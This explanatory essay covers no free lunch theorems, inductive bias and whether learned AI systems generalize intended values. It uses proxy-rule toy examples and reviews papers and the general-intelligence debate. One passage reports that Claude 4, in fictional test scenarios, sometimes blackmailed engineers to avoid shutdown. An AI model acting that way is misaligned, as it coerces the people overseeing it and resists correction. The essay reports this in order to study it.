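# What no free lunch theorems imply about whether learned systems generalize human values

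## Why does learning from examples need assumptions?

A finite set of examples fits many different rules, so a learner needs assumptions beyond the examples to choose one. This simple fact needs no theorem, and it underlies disputes about general intelligence and about whether an AI system that learns good behavior from examples also learns the values behind it. Researchers have cited no free lunch theorems in these disputes. The theorems prove that, averaged evenly over every possible problem, no learning method predicts unseen cases better than any other.

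In machine learning, a program called the learner works out a rule from examples instead of receiving the rule from a programmer. The examples form the training set, and each one pairs an input with its correct output, or label. The learner tries to recover the target function, which is the true rule from inputs to correct outputs. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) treats a learner as any mapping from training sets to rules that label every possible input. This definition is broad enough to include a procedure that predicts a tasty breakfast after two bad ones in a row, as well as one that predicts a tasty breakfast whatever happened before.

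### A system with three features

Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate the problem with bowls of oatmeal that have three yes/no features. The same format works for a small moral example. Suppose a system has to decide whether to act on someone's behalf, and it has three facts about each case:

- B: acting benefits the person.
- A: the rater would approve. (A rater is a person or model whose judgments supply the training signal.)
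- S: the person is a stranger.

The designers' intended rule is that the system should act if the action benefits the person. The raters in training happen to approve of exactly those actions that benefit the person, so approval (A) equals benefit (B) in every example. Three yes/no features allow eight inputs, but only the four where A equals B occur in training.

| B (benefit) | A (approval) | S (stranger) | Occurs in training | "Act if B" | "Act if A" |
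|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | yes | hold back | hold back |
| no | no | yes | yes | hold back | hold back |
| yes | yes | no | yes | act | act |
| yes | yes | yes | yes | act | act |
| yes | no | no | no | act | hold back |
| yes | no | yes | no | act | hold back |
| no | yes | no | no | hold back | act |
| no | yes | yes | no | hold back | act |

"Act if the rater would approve" is a proxy rule, meaning a different rule that agrees with the intended one in training. Both rules fit all four training inputs, but they disagree on the other four. A system that follows the proxy will withhold help that a rater would wrongly object to and do useless or harmful things that look good to a rater.

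These two rules are not the only candidates. Each of the four unseen inputs can carry either label, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 ways to complete the table. Under "act only if B and A both hold", the system holds back in all four unseen cases, while under "act if either holds" it acts in all four. S may also matter, although it made no difference in training. The rule "act if it benefits the person, unless the person is a stranger and the rater would object" fits every training example too.

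Larger problems have the same structure. In *7.6 Limitations*, a section of their artificial intelligence textbook, Poole and Mackworth describe a rule as having one free bit for every possible input. A training example fixes only the bit for its own input. Ten yes/no features give 1,024 possible inputs, so a thousand distinct examples leave 24 bits open, and nearly 17 million rules still fit the data. More data doesn't help if it is all of one kind. For example, a million more examples in which A equals B would leave the same sixteen candidate rules.

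### Hume's problem

The philosopher David Hume described this gap in 1739. *The Problem of Induction*, Henderson's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reconstructs the argument using Hume's example of bread. Bread has nourished people so far, so they expect the next loaf to nourish them too. This expectation assumes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Logic cannot establish that resemblance, because there is no contradiction in a loaf that looks like all the others but poisons whoever eats it. Experience cannot establish it either, because every argument from past experience to future cases already assumes it. Hume attributed such inferences to custom, a habit of mind that no argument supports.

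The three-feature system would need more than the assumption Hume identified, that the future will resemble the past. Even if the rule behind the training labels holds everywhere and forever, the labels don't determine which rule it is, because sixteen rules fit them.

### Inductive bias, priors and description length

When several rules fit the training data equally well, whatever makes a learner choose one over the others is its inductive bias. In a 1995 survey, Gordon and desJardins quote the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's older definition: "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", apart from consistency with the examples. Bias in this sense is not a flaw, since a learner without any would have no basis for predictions. Gordon and desJardins distinguish representational bias, which limits the rules a learner can express, from procedural bias, which affects how it searches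 among them. If the three-feature system could express only rules of the form "act if this one feature is present", that limit would cut the sixteen candidates to two. Sterkenburg and Grünwald consider the need for a bias the sound lesson of the no free lunch theorems, at least for a learner that receives only data.

A prior expresses a bias in numbers by assigning each candidate rule a probability before any examples arrive. There are 256 ways to label eight inputs, so a uniform prior, which treats every possible target function as equally likely, gives each rule a probability of 1/256. The four training labels then eliminate 240 rules and leave sixteen, all still equally likely. For any unseen input, eight of the sixteen rules give the label "act" and eight give "hold back", so the learner can't predict the label better than chance.

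In *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies*, an essay written partly as a dialogue, one speaker has filled in a function by rolling a die separately for each input. The speaker reveals a few of the outputs as "hints" and asks the other speaker to guess another. The hints are worthless because each output came from its own roll. A uniform prior makes the strong assumption that no case has anything to do with any other, though it can look like modest ignorance. Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe it as an assumption that learning is impossible.

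So a learner needs an unequal prior, and a common choice is to favor simple rules. One measure of simplicity is description length, the number of bits needed to state a rule in a given language. Here is a tiny language for the example. If the first bit is 0, the rule is "act if one particular feature is present", and two more bits name the feature. If the first bit is 1, a complete table follows, with one bit for each of the eight inputs. "Act if B" then takes 3 bits. Compare a rule that follows B and A when they agree, acts on approval alone unless the person is a stranger, and acts on benefit alone only if the person is a stranger. It has no short form in this language, so it takes the full 9 bits. With thirty features in place of three, a single-feature rule would take 6 bits and a table more than a billion. (Another language would give other lengths.)

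If the prior instead halves a rule's weight for every bit in its shortest description, "act if B" and "act if A" each get 64 times the weight of any rule that needs the table. After training, each of them holds about 45 percent of the probability, and the other fourteen surviving rules share the remaining 10 percent. The preference for short descriptions makes those fourteen rules unlikely, but it does not separate the intended rule from the proxy. A labeled case in which B and A differ would separate them. One such label that matches the intended rule would raise "act if B" to about 90 percent. Under the uniform prior, the same label would settle that one input and leave the other three as uncertain as before.

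### Where language models get their biases

Most current arguments about learned values concern language models, which developers train in stages. In pretraining, they train a network to predict very large amounts of text. This produces what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls a "base model", which has a broad stock of information. Fine-tuning then shapes how the model behaves through further training on chosen examples or feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides a prominent form of fine-tuning, which uses raters, into three steps: train a language model that can follow users' questions, collect people's preferences and train a second "reward model" on them, then adjust the language model so that its answers score well with the reward model. Lambert notes that reward models are often proxies for the true objective, so feature A is less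 artificial than it may look. This kind of training rewards predicted approval, and anything else the developers wanted depends on how the model generalizes.

Pretraining gives a model an inductive bias before fine-tuning starts, and developers can alter that bias. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small base model on different sets of documents. One set attributed certain cheese preferences to a concern for affordability, the other to a fondness for American culture. Both copies then went through identical fine-tuning on examples of those preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Afterwards, the first copy favored cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. The fine-tuning data fitted both values equally well, so the difference came from the earlier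 documents. This is a toy experiment, but it comes close to directly demonstrating the tie in the table above.

Ties like this matter only under distribution shift, when the situations a system meets later differ from those it was trained on. In the example, the shift occurs when benefit and approval no longer coincide. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a real shift at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, the data meant to make it helpful, honest and harmless consisted overwhelmingly of ordinary chat. Testers then placed the model in fictional dilemmas where it could use tools and act on its own, and it sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown.

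Kutasov and colleagues suspect that a model reverts to its "pretraining prior" in situations that its safety training barely covers. They use "prior" more loosely than a statistician would, to mean the expectations about how an AI behaves that the model picked up from text, including science fiction. One piece of evidence is that misbehavior became more frequent when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This fits their explanation but does not rule out others.

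### Representing values and acting on them

Here, a system generalizes human values if it acts as intended in situations unlike those in training. A system can represent people's values, meaning that it contains usable information about what they want, without that information determining what it does. For example, the three-feature system always receives B, the fact about benefit, as an input, but it does not use B if it follows the rule "act if A".

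Experiments on language models find a gap roughly like this. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, built 15,000 multiple-choice questions from requests for advice on Reddit, with each answer expressing a different value, such as security or benevolence. When they named a value and asked for the matching answer, four models picked it 88.7 percent of the time on average. Across ten models, however, the values the models endorsed on a standard questionnaire correlated at only 0.32 with the values expressed in their free choices. Part of that gap is not specific to models, since the correlation for human participants was only 0.41. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, compared models' stated values with the dialogue they wrote across 4,941 scenarios, and found a mismatch that persisted even when the models first reasoned explicitly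 about values.

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the situation in the table. It showed nine models from 2024 and 2025 a series of choices by one user in which a value and a surface feature always went together. For instance, the user might always prefer an option that avoids harm and uses formal language to one that promotes justice and uses informal language. The test question then swapped the pairing and asked which option the user would pick. The models followed the value 30 percent of the time, while guessing would give 50 percent. Increasing the number of examples from 5 to 40 changed almost nothing, as one would expect when every example has the same ambiguity. An explicit instruction to go by the underlying value raised the figure only to 33 percent. Yet when a prompt named the values involved, models matched them to the options with high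 accuracy.

All of these examples were in the prompt, so the result concerns the biases that already trained models apply to new choices. Fine-tuning on the same choices might give a different result. Calling the models' answers mistakes in reasoning would also be unfair, because the surface feature explained every choice they had seen as well as the value did.

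## What do the no free lunch theorems prove?

The original no free lunch theorem concerns supervised learning, which is learning from labeled examples. It proves that under a uniform prior, every learner has the same expected error rate on inputs that did not occur in training (off-training-set error). Schaffer (1994), in *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance*, presented it as a law by which good performance in some situations is always offset by equally bad performance in others. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, generalized it. According to Sterkenburg and Grünwald, Wolpert credited the name "no free lunch" to David Haussler.

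Other results are also called no free lunch theorems, including one about search and one about the worst problem a learner can face. They rest on different assumptions, so an argument about learned values has to make clear which theorem it uses.

### The theorem for learning from examples

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, prove a compact version. Let X be a finite set of inputs and Y a finite set of labels. The target function f gives each input one label. A learner sees the labels of some inputs and then guesses the label of every other input, and its off-training-set error is the fraction of these guesses that are wrong. If every possible f is equally likely, the expected error of any learner, on any choice of training inputs, is

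(|Y| − 1) / |Y|

where |Y| is the number of labels. With two labels, this is 1/2. The proof takes four steps:

1. Fix the training labels and pick any unseen input x. Of the target functions that fit the training labels, equally many give x each of the possible labels, because changing the label of x alone turns a function that fits into another function that fits. So each label of x has probability 1/|Y|, whatever the training labels were.
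2. The learner's guess for x can depend only on the training labels (and perhaps on random choices of its own). It is therefore right with probability 1/|Y|.
3. The same holds for every other unseen input. Expected values add up even when the guesses depend on one another, so the expected fraction of correct guesses is also 1/|Y|.
4. This is true for every possible set of training labels, so it is true on average over all of them.

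Nothing in the proof depends on how the learner arrives at its guesses. A large neural network and a coin get the same average.

The three-feature system is small enough to check by counting. Its four training inputs leave four unseen inputs and sixteen ways to label them. Take any prediction for those four inputs. It gets all four right for one of the sixteen completions, three right for four of them, two right for six, one right for four and none right for one. The average is two out of four. This table gives the number of correct unseen cases for four rules that a learner might choose after training:

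| Rule the learner chooses | Target: "act if B" | Target: "act if A" | Target: "act only if both" | Target: "act if either" | Average over all 16 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Act if B" | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| "Act if A" | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| "Act only if both" | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| "Act if either" | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

If a learner chooses the proxy when the target is the intended rule, or vice versa, it gets every case outside training wrong despite a perfect training score.

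The result still holds without two of the simplifications made here. First, the labels can be noisy. In the version that Sterkenburg and Grünwald restate, each input has its own probability of carrying a given label, and the uniform prior makes every value of that probability between 0 and 1 equally likely, separately for each input. Second, the inputs can come from any distribution. In the example, benefit without approval could be far more common than approval without benefit, and a learner would still do no better than chance on either.

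Counting all mistakes equally does limit what the theorem shows, however. Suppose wrongly acting has a loss of 3 and wrongly holding back has a loss of 1. Under the uniform prior, a system that holds back in every unseen case has an average loss of 0.5 per case, while one that always acts has an average loss of 1.5. The theorem does not rule out this advantage for caution, but the advantage comes entirely from knowing the losses, not from the training examples.

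### Performance as a match between learner and problems

The equal averages are a special case of a more general formula. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, calls it an inner product, which is what one gets by multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. Write d for the training set and h for the rule that the learner chooses. Then

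expected error = Σ P(h | d) × E(h, f) × P(f | d), summed over all pairs of h and f.

P(h | d) is the probability that the learner chooses h after training on d. It describes the learner completely and contains nothing about the world. P(f | d) is the probability that f is the target given d, which doesn't depend on the learner. E(h, f) is the fraction of unseen inputs on which h and f disagree. (Wolpert's formula gives the probability of each possible error value, while the one above gives the average error.) The more probability a learner gives to rules that agree with the likely targets on unseen inputs, the lower its average error.

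For example, suppose that in the world where the three-feature system operates, given the training data, the target has a 0.9 probability of being "act if B" and a 0.1 probability of being "act if A". A learner that chooses "act if B" has an expected error of 0.1, and one that chooses "act if A" has an expected error of 0.9. If the two probabilities are swapped, the two errors are swapped too. With a uniform P(f | d), both errors are 0.5.

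A prior that is far from uniform can still give this result. The earlier prior that favored short descriptions left "act if B" and "act if A" equally likely after training. These two rules give opposite labels in every unseen case, and the other fourteen surviving rules split seven to seven. Each unseen label is therefore equally likely to be "act" or "hold back", and every learner has an expected error of 1/2.

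Wolpert makes the same point in general terms. An algorithm suits real problems only if their distribution favors the answers it gives, so showing that the distribution is not uniform does not by itself show which algorithm to use.

Wolpert also insists that the theorems do not advocate a uniform prior. They use the uniform average to compare algorithms without assuming anything about which problems occur. Each row of the table above adds up to 32 correct answers over the sixteen targets, and so would a row for any other prediction. If one learner does better than another on some set of targets, it must therefore do worse by the same total on the rest. This arithmetic holds whether or not real problems resemble the uniform prior.

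Wolpert also averages over all possible priors, giving each equal weight, but this step is less convincing. By symmetry, every target has the same average probability, so the algorithms tie again. In earlier work, Wolpert took this to mean that the uniform prior is the average case rather than an odd exception. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this only moves the assumption of equal weights from targets to priors, where it can be doubted just as easily. Their reply seems right, so although the theorem about priors is true, it gives no independent reason to regard the uniform prior as typical.

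### Anti-cross-validation

Cross-validation is a standard way to choose between learning methods. A researcher sets aside part of the data, trains each candidate method on the rest and counts its errors on the part set aside, usually repeating this with different parts. The researcher then keeps the method that makes the fewest errors. Anti-cross-validation uses the same procedure but keeps the method that makes the most errors.

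Wolpert imagines two scientists with the same favorite methods, one of whom chooses among them by cross-validation and the other by anti-cross-validation. Each scientist's whole procedure turns a training set into predictions, so it counts as a learner and the theorem applies to it. Averaged over all targets, the two scientists therefore do equally well on unseen inputs.

In the three-feature system, let the two candidates be "act if B" and "never act". The first gets all four training cases right and the second gets two, so cross-validation chooses "act if B" and anti-cross-validation chooses "never act". Outside training, these rules differ only in the two cases with benefit but no approval. Each method does better for four of the sixteen completions, and they tie for the other eight. One of the targets that favor anti-cross-validation is the ordinary rule "act only if B and A both hold".

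Wolpert concedes that in larger problems it is difficult to construct targets for which anti-cross-validation outperforms cross-validation, and that it is hard to imagine a scientist who would prefer it. His argument is meant to show that anyone who prefers cross-validation must be assuming some relation between the candidate methods and the problems they will be used on. He writes that nobody has formalized this relation. Researchers often argue about whether to favor smooth functions or short programs, but they rarely question judging methods on data held back from training. Testing a scientific theory on new experiments relies on the same assumption.

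Two algorithms can also have equal averages if one beats the other by a wide margin on a few targets and loses on many others, but never by much. Wolpert speculates that such differences might eventually justify cross-validation without a prior, but this has not been shown.

### The search theorem and closure under permutation

In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved a separate theorem about search. A search algorithm tries to find an input with a good value, such as a low-cost design. Unlike the learner above, it chooses which input to test next and can base that choice on the values found so far.

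Let v be a sequence of m values and a an algorithm. The theorem is that

Σ P(v | f, m, a), summed over all functions f, is the same for every algorithm a.

If all functions are equally likely, the value at an untested input is independent of the values already found, so every algorithm has the same chance of finding any given sequence of values in its first m tests. All algorithms therefore perform equally well on average by any measure that depends only on the values found. For example, hill climbing, which moves toward higher values, is no better on average at finding a maximum than random search or hill descending, which moves toward lower values.

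Suppose an auditor wants to find an input on which the three-feature system should act, and can look up the correct decision for each of the eight possible inputs, one at a time. Of the 256 ways to label the inputs, the first check succeeds for 128, the second check is the first to succeed for 64, the third for 32, and so on. These counts are the same for any order of checking, including one the auditor adapts to earlier results.

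Wolpert and Macready count only tests of new inputs, so an algorithm that retests old ones can still perform worse in practice. They also don't count computing time.

The search theorem also holds for some priors that are not uniform over all functions. A set of functions is closed under permutation if shuffling the outputs of any function in the set among its inputs always produces a function that is also in the set. If all functions in such a set are equally likely and all others are impossible, all search algorithms still perform equally well on average. If the set is not closed under permutation but its functions are still equally likely, some algorithms do better on average than others.

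Eight functions give the label "act" to exactly one of the eight inputs. Shuffling the labels of any of these functions gives a function in the same set, so the set is closed under shuffling, and every order of checking needs 4.5 checks on average to find the "act" case. The three rules "act if A", "act if B" and "act if S" each label four inputs "act". They are only three of the 70 ways to place four such labels on eight inputs, so this set is far from closed. Under all three rules, an auditor who starts with the case in which all three features are present finds an "act" label on the first check, while one who starts with the case in which none is present never does.

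Closure under permutation is not enough for the supervised theorem. Suppose that, for the eight functions with a single "act" label, the four training labels are all "hold back". A learner that predicts "hold back" for the other four inputs gets three right, while one that predicts "act" gets only one right. Shuffling preserves the number of "act" labels, so a learner can do better by predicting the more common label. An argument about how a system generalizes therefore needs more than the search theorem's weaker condition.

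### The worst-case theorem

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, a standard textbook, prove a no free lunch theorem with no prior in its conclusion. Their Theorem 5.1 covers any learner for problems with two labels and any training set size m below half the number of possible inputs. For each such learner there is a distribution of labeled inputs with two properties:

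- Some rule makes no errors at all on it.
- With probability at least 1/7 over the random choice of m training examples, the learner's chosen rule has an error rate of at least 1/8.

The error rate here covers all inputs the distribution can produce, including those seen in training. The size condition is easy to meet, since with thirty yes/no features the theorem applies to every training set of fewer than about 537 million examples.

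The proof uses the uniform average as a tool, as Wolpert describes. Consider every way to label 2m equally common inputs. A training set of m examples covers at most half of these inputs. On the others, the learner's average error over all labelings is 1/2, so its average error over the 2m inputs is at least 1/4. At least one labeling must be as bad for the learner as the average, so the learner has an expected error of at least 1/4 on that single problem. The constants in the theorem follow because an error rate can't exceed 1. If the probability that the learner had an error rate of at least 1/8 were below 1/7, its expected error would be below 1/4. Hirata (2025), in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, formalized the theorem for computer checking.

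Another learner, which ignores its data and always chooses the right rule for the bad problem, solves that problem perfectly. So each learner fails at a problem that another learner can solve. The theorem does not show how common such problems are, or whether any resemble tasks that people care about.

Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, calls results of this kind absolute because they need no probabilities over problems, and proves several more. In one of them, a learner sees an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and predicts each next digit. It succeeds if all its predictions are right from some point on. Any method succeeds on only countably many sequences, which could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and fails on uncountably many others. Once a method stops making mistakes, its predictions determine the rest of the sequence, so each sequence on which it succeeds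 corresponds to a finite beginning, and there are only countably many of those.

In the same setting, for every method there is a better one. Every method fails on some sequence, and a second method can predict that sequence for as long as the digits match it, then switch to the original method if they stop matching. The second method succeeds on every sequence the first does, plus one more. Belot quotes the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who concluded from an early result of this kind that there can be no cleverest learning machine. Some methods are therefore strictly better than others, even though none is best. The claim that all learners are equally good depends on the uniform average and does not follow from worst-case results.

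### Why proofs of reliable learning do not conflict with this

Learning theorists have also proved that certain methods learn reliably. One such method is empirical risk minimization, which starts from a fixed class of rules and chooses the one with the fewest errors on the training set. Sterkenburg and Grünwald derive a simple guarantee for it. If the class contains N rules, and n training examples come independently from the same distribution as the test cases, then the expected error of the chosen rule exceeds that of the best rule in the class by at most

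√(ln N / 2n).

With 1,000 rules and 10,000 examples, this is less than two percentage points. The guarantee holds for every target function, so it seems at first to contradict the no free lunch theorems.

This guarantee is compatible with the worst-case theorem because it compares the chosen rule only with others in the same class. If every rule in the class is bad, the chosen rule will be bad too. Putting every possible rule into the class doesn't solve the problem. With thirty yes/no features and a million examples, the formula then gives a limit above 19, which is useless because an error rate never exceeds 1.

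The conflict with the theorem about averages is harder to resolve. Consider a perverse method that chooses the rule with the most training errors. By the same mathematics, its error is close to that of the worst rule in the class. Yet under the uniform prior both methods must have an expected off-training-set error of 1/2. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that, when there is enough data for the guarantee to be tight, the best and worst rules in the class must both have expected errors close to 1/2 under that prior. Even the best rule is then expected to do little better than chance, so it makes no difference which method chooses the rule.

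Wolpert explains the compatibility differently, partly by noting that the guarantees usually count errors on all inputs, while the no free lunch theorem counts only errors on unseen ones. This difference rarely matters much in large problems. In an example from Sterkenburg and Grünwald, with forty yes/no features, all inputs equally likely and fewer than a million training examples, the two expected error rates differ by less than about one in a million.

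The second feature is more important. The guarantees fix the target function and average over training sets, whereas someone with one particular training set wants to know about the target. Suppose that some rule from a class of 1,000 fits 10,000 distinct examples perfectly. Under the uniform prior, the probability of this is below 1 in 2^9990. If it happened anyway, someone who kept that prior would have to call it a coincidence and treat the next unseen label as a coin flip. Most people would give up the prior instead. Even if the fit were a coincidence, the guarantee would still be true, because it limits how often such misleading training sets occur. This is why Wolpert could prove in 1996 that, without a further assumption, a low training error, a large training set and a small class of rules (by a standard measure of its size) do not together make a low off-training-set error probable.

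Cross-validation also has a relative guarantee. For a simple version with k candidate methods, Sterkenburg and Grünwald show that its expected error exceeds that of the best candidate, trained on half the data, by at most √(ln k / n). Anti-cross-validation's error instead approaches that of the worst candidate. They take this as a sound reason to prefer cross-validation once the candidates are given. The guarantee does not show that any candidate is good, so it leaves open Wolpert's question about how the candidates relate to the world.

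For learned values, the guarantee's most important condition is that training and test cases come from the same distribution. "Act if A" makes no errors on the three-feature system's training distribution, so a learner that chooses it satisfies the guarantee as fully as one that chooses "act if B". The guarantee no longer applies once the system encounters cases in which benefit and approval differ.

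### What each version assumes and leaves open

- The supervised theorem of Schaffer and Wolpert assumes that all target functions are equally likely and that all mistakes count equally, and it considers only unseen inputs. It leaves open how learners compare under most other priors.
- The inner product formula works with any prior. It leaves open what the real distribution of problems is and how well a given learner matches it.
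- The search theorem of Wolpert and Macready assumes that functions are equally likely whenever they differ only by a shuffling of outputs, and that success depends only on the values found at new inputs. It leaves open how well a learner predicts values that it has not looked up.
- The worst-case theorem of Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David assumes a training set smaller than half the number of possible inputs, and it lets the problem depend on the learner. It leaves open whether that learner fails on any problem of practical interest.
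- The sequence result of Belot assumes that any infinite sequence may occur and asks for perfect prediction from some point on. It leaves open how a method does on the sequences that people actually meet.

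## Do the theorems show that machine learning or general intelligence cannot work?

The theorems do not show that machine learning or general intelligence cannot work, because the problems people care about look nothing like a uniform draw from all possible problems. Researchers have used the theorems to argue that each domain needs its own specially designed learner and that general intelligence is impossible, but neither conclusion follows. The theorems do limit what defenders of general learning can claim.

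### Does each domain need its own learner?

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) describes a common intuition that, because no learner can solve every problem, a practitioner has to look at the data and pick a suitable learner by hand. The practitioner might pick a small network when examples are scarce, or a convolutional network for photographs, because convolutional networks detect the same local patterns all over an image.

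The theorem about averages does not support this advice. Under a uniform prior, an expert-designed learner has the same expected error on unseen inputs as any other, 1/2. If the expert's knowledge does help, the prior is not uniform and the theorem no longer applies. It is then an empirical question how much of the useful knowledge is specific to one domain. The worst-case theorem gives the advice a little more support, since every learner fails on some problem that another learner solves, though that may be a problem nobody wants to solve.

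Goldblum and colleagues also ask whether a program could replace the practitioner. Suppose it trains 100 million candidate models and keeps the one with the fewest errors on 20,000 held-out examples. There is a more than 99 percent chance that the chosen model's error rate on new examples from the same source will be within 3.4 percentage points of its held-out error rate. Nobody would train that many models, but the calculation shows that the held-out error rate remains a reliable estimate even when the program chooses from a huge list.

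In an experiment, they combined the outputs of GoogLeNet, an image network that does well on small datasets, and ViT-B/16, a larger one that does better on big datasets. A penalty discouraged reliance on the larger network unless the data required it. The combination did well on both small and big datasets, so nobody had to choose between the networks by hand.

### LeCun, Hassabis and the word "general"

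In a 2022 interview, the neuroscientist Blake Richards argued that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that is good at literally anything is mathematically impossible, because no learning algorithm can beat all others on all tasks. He added that "all tasks" includes many bizarre ones that nobody needs an AI system to do. He still expected separate systems for science, robotics and conversation, but because networks of the time transferred poorly between distant tasks, not because of the theorem.

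Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, went further in December 2025 on *EP20* of the podcast The Information Bottleneck. The Decoder's news article *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes him as saying that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that human intelligence is highly specialized and only seems general to humans. One of his examples was chess, which people play badly compared with computers because they lack the memory to search many lines of play.

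Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that any definition of AGI that covers literally everything computable is infeasible because of the no free lunch theorem. They restate the point in terms of energy, arguing that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each.

The energy argument is separate from the theorem, which holds even for a learner with unlimited energy and computing time. The energy argument also assumes that work on one task does not help with the others. But Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure, and hurts when they compete for a network's capacity.

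They also expect specialists to outperform generalists. In their example, an AI system that folds both proteins and laundry will not match a protein specialist at folding proteins unless it contains specialized parts. The theorem gives no reason to expect this, because specialists and generalists have the same average performance over all possible problems. One learner could be excellent at both proteins and laundry, with the offsetting failures falling on problems that nobody ever poses. A program that recognizes the task and passes it to the right specialist would be such a learner, and the exception for specialized parts allows for it. The remaining claim is an engineering one about limited capacity. AlphaFold, the protein-folding system they cite, shows that a narrow focus can work very well, but not that a broader system could never equal it.

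Their last argument is that a finite brain can represent only a tiny fraction of all possible functions. This is true, and easy to check for a computer. A machine with 125 terabytes of memory has 10^15 bits, so it can be in at most 2^(10^15) states and represent at most that many rules. Fifty yes/no features already allow more than 1.1 × 10^15 inputs, and therefore more than 2^(1.1 × 10^15) rules. The machine can represent almost none of them. But the same is true of every finite system, however specialized, and nearly all of the missing rules are tables with no pattern. The count doesn't show whether the machine is missing any rule that someone needs.

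Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues define universal intelligence as the ability to act intelligently in all computable environments. Hassabis described an architecture that could in theory, "in the Turing Machine sense", learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. A Turing machine is an idealized computer with unlimited memory. According to The Decoder, Hassabis granted that any finite system must specialize somewhat in the problems it is learning.

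That concession is correct, but the claim about learning anything computable is too strong. A machine that can run any program still needs some way to pick the right program from examples, and extra time and memory don't supply one. More data doesn't always help either. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite a proof by Hilary Putnam that applies to any computable method for predicting the next digit of a sequence of 0s and 1s. Putnam constructs a sequence in which each digit is the opposite of what the method predicts, so the method is wrong at every step. Because the method is computable, the sequence is too, so a different program can predict it perfectly.

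A weaker version of Hassabis's position still holds. A flexible system whose biases suit the problems people meet could learn a very wide range of things, which is what most people mean by "general". Goldfeder and colleagues propose a different goal, a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and also at useful tasks they cannot. The two sides therefore disagree more about what to call such a capability, and whether to build it as a single system, than about what is possible.

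### How far real data is from random

Compression can test whether real data could be a uniform random draw. Most long random strings have no description much shorter than themselves, because there are far fewer short descriptions than long strings. Goldblum and colleagues compressed a large collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes, counting the program needed to decompress it. If the collection were a uniform random draw, the probability of compressing it this far would be below 1 in 10^1,292,913,987. When they shuffled the data first, the result was 837 megabytes, so the saving did not come just from a wasteful file format.

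For supervised learning, the labels matter more than the inputs, and a trained classifier can compress them. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the inputs and a classifier p, which gives a probability to each possible label. The sender can encode the correct labels so that a label with probability q takes about log₂(1/q) bits. Expected labels are then cheap and surprising ones expensive. Counting the bits for the classifier as well, this gives

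K(Y|X) / n ≤ CE / ln 2 + (K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + c) / n.

- K(Y|X) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the labels Y when given the inputs X. Dividing by n, the number of examples, gives bits per label.
- CE is the cross-entropy, the average of ln(1/q) over the correct labels. Dividing by ln 2 converts it to bits.
- K(p) is the length of the shortest program for the classifier.
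- 2 log₂ K(p) is a small overhead for joining the two descriptions, and c is a constant that depends on the programming language.

For example, suppose a classifier always gives the correct label a probability of 0.9. Encoding a million yes/no labels with it takes about 0.15 bits per label. If describing the classifier takes another 100,000 bits, the total is about 252,000 bits, compared with a million for listing the labels directly.

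Goldblum and colleagues did this with small networks on tables of data from many fields, and with convolutional networks on two standard sets of labeled images. They balanced the tables so that every label was equally common, because a lopsided mix is easy to compress. On most of the tables and both sets of images, the compressed labels took far less space than a direct list, which would almost never happen with random labels.

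Their Theorem 3.1 connects incompressible labels to failed learning. Suppose that each of n inputs gets a label at random, with C labels equally likely. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier p satisfies

CE(p) ≥ ln C − (ln 2 / n) × (K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + log₂(1/δ) + c).

Here ln C is the cross-entropy of a classifier that guesses, giving every label the same probability. The remaining terms give the most that p can improve on guessing. This maximum grows with the length of the classifier's program and shrinks as the dataset grows. The term log₂(1/δ) accounts for the possibility that p does well by chance, so a smaller δ makes the bound more likely to hold but weaker.

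The proof is a counting argument. There are C^n ways to label the inputs but fewer than 2^(k+1) programs of at most k bits, so hardly any labelings have a program much shorter than a direct list. By the first inequality, a short and accurate classifier would provide such a program, so hardly any labelings can have such a classifier. With a million random yes/no labels, the same 100,000-bit classifier could not get its cross-entropy below about 0.62, compared with 0.69 for guessing, except by a one-in-a-million coincidence.

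Unlike Wolpert's theorem, this one concerns labels that the classifier has already seen. It even allows a perfect fit if the classifier is long enough to store every label. Storage does not help with new inputs, though, and a further bound relates description length to prediction. With probability at least 1 − δ, a rule's error rate on new inputs from the same distribution exceeds its training error rate by at most

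√((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where K is the length of the rule's description in bits. It resembles the earlier guarantee for a class of N rules, with K ln 2 taking the place of ln N. If a rule takes 10,000 bits to state and the training set has a million examples, the gap is at most about six percentage points, with 99 percent probability.

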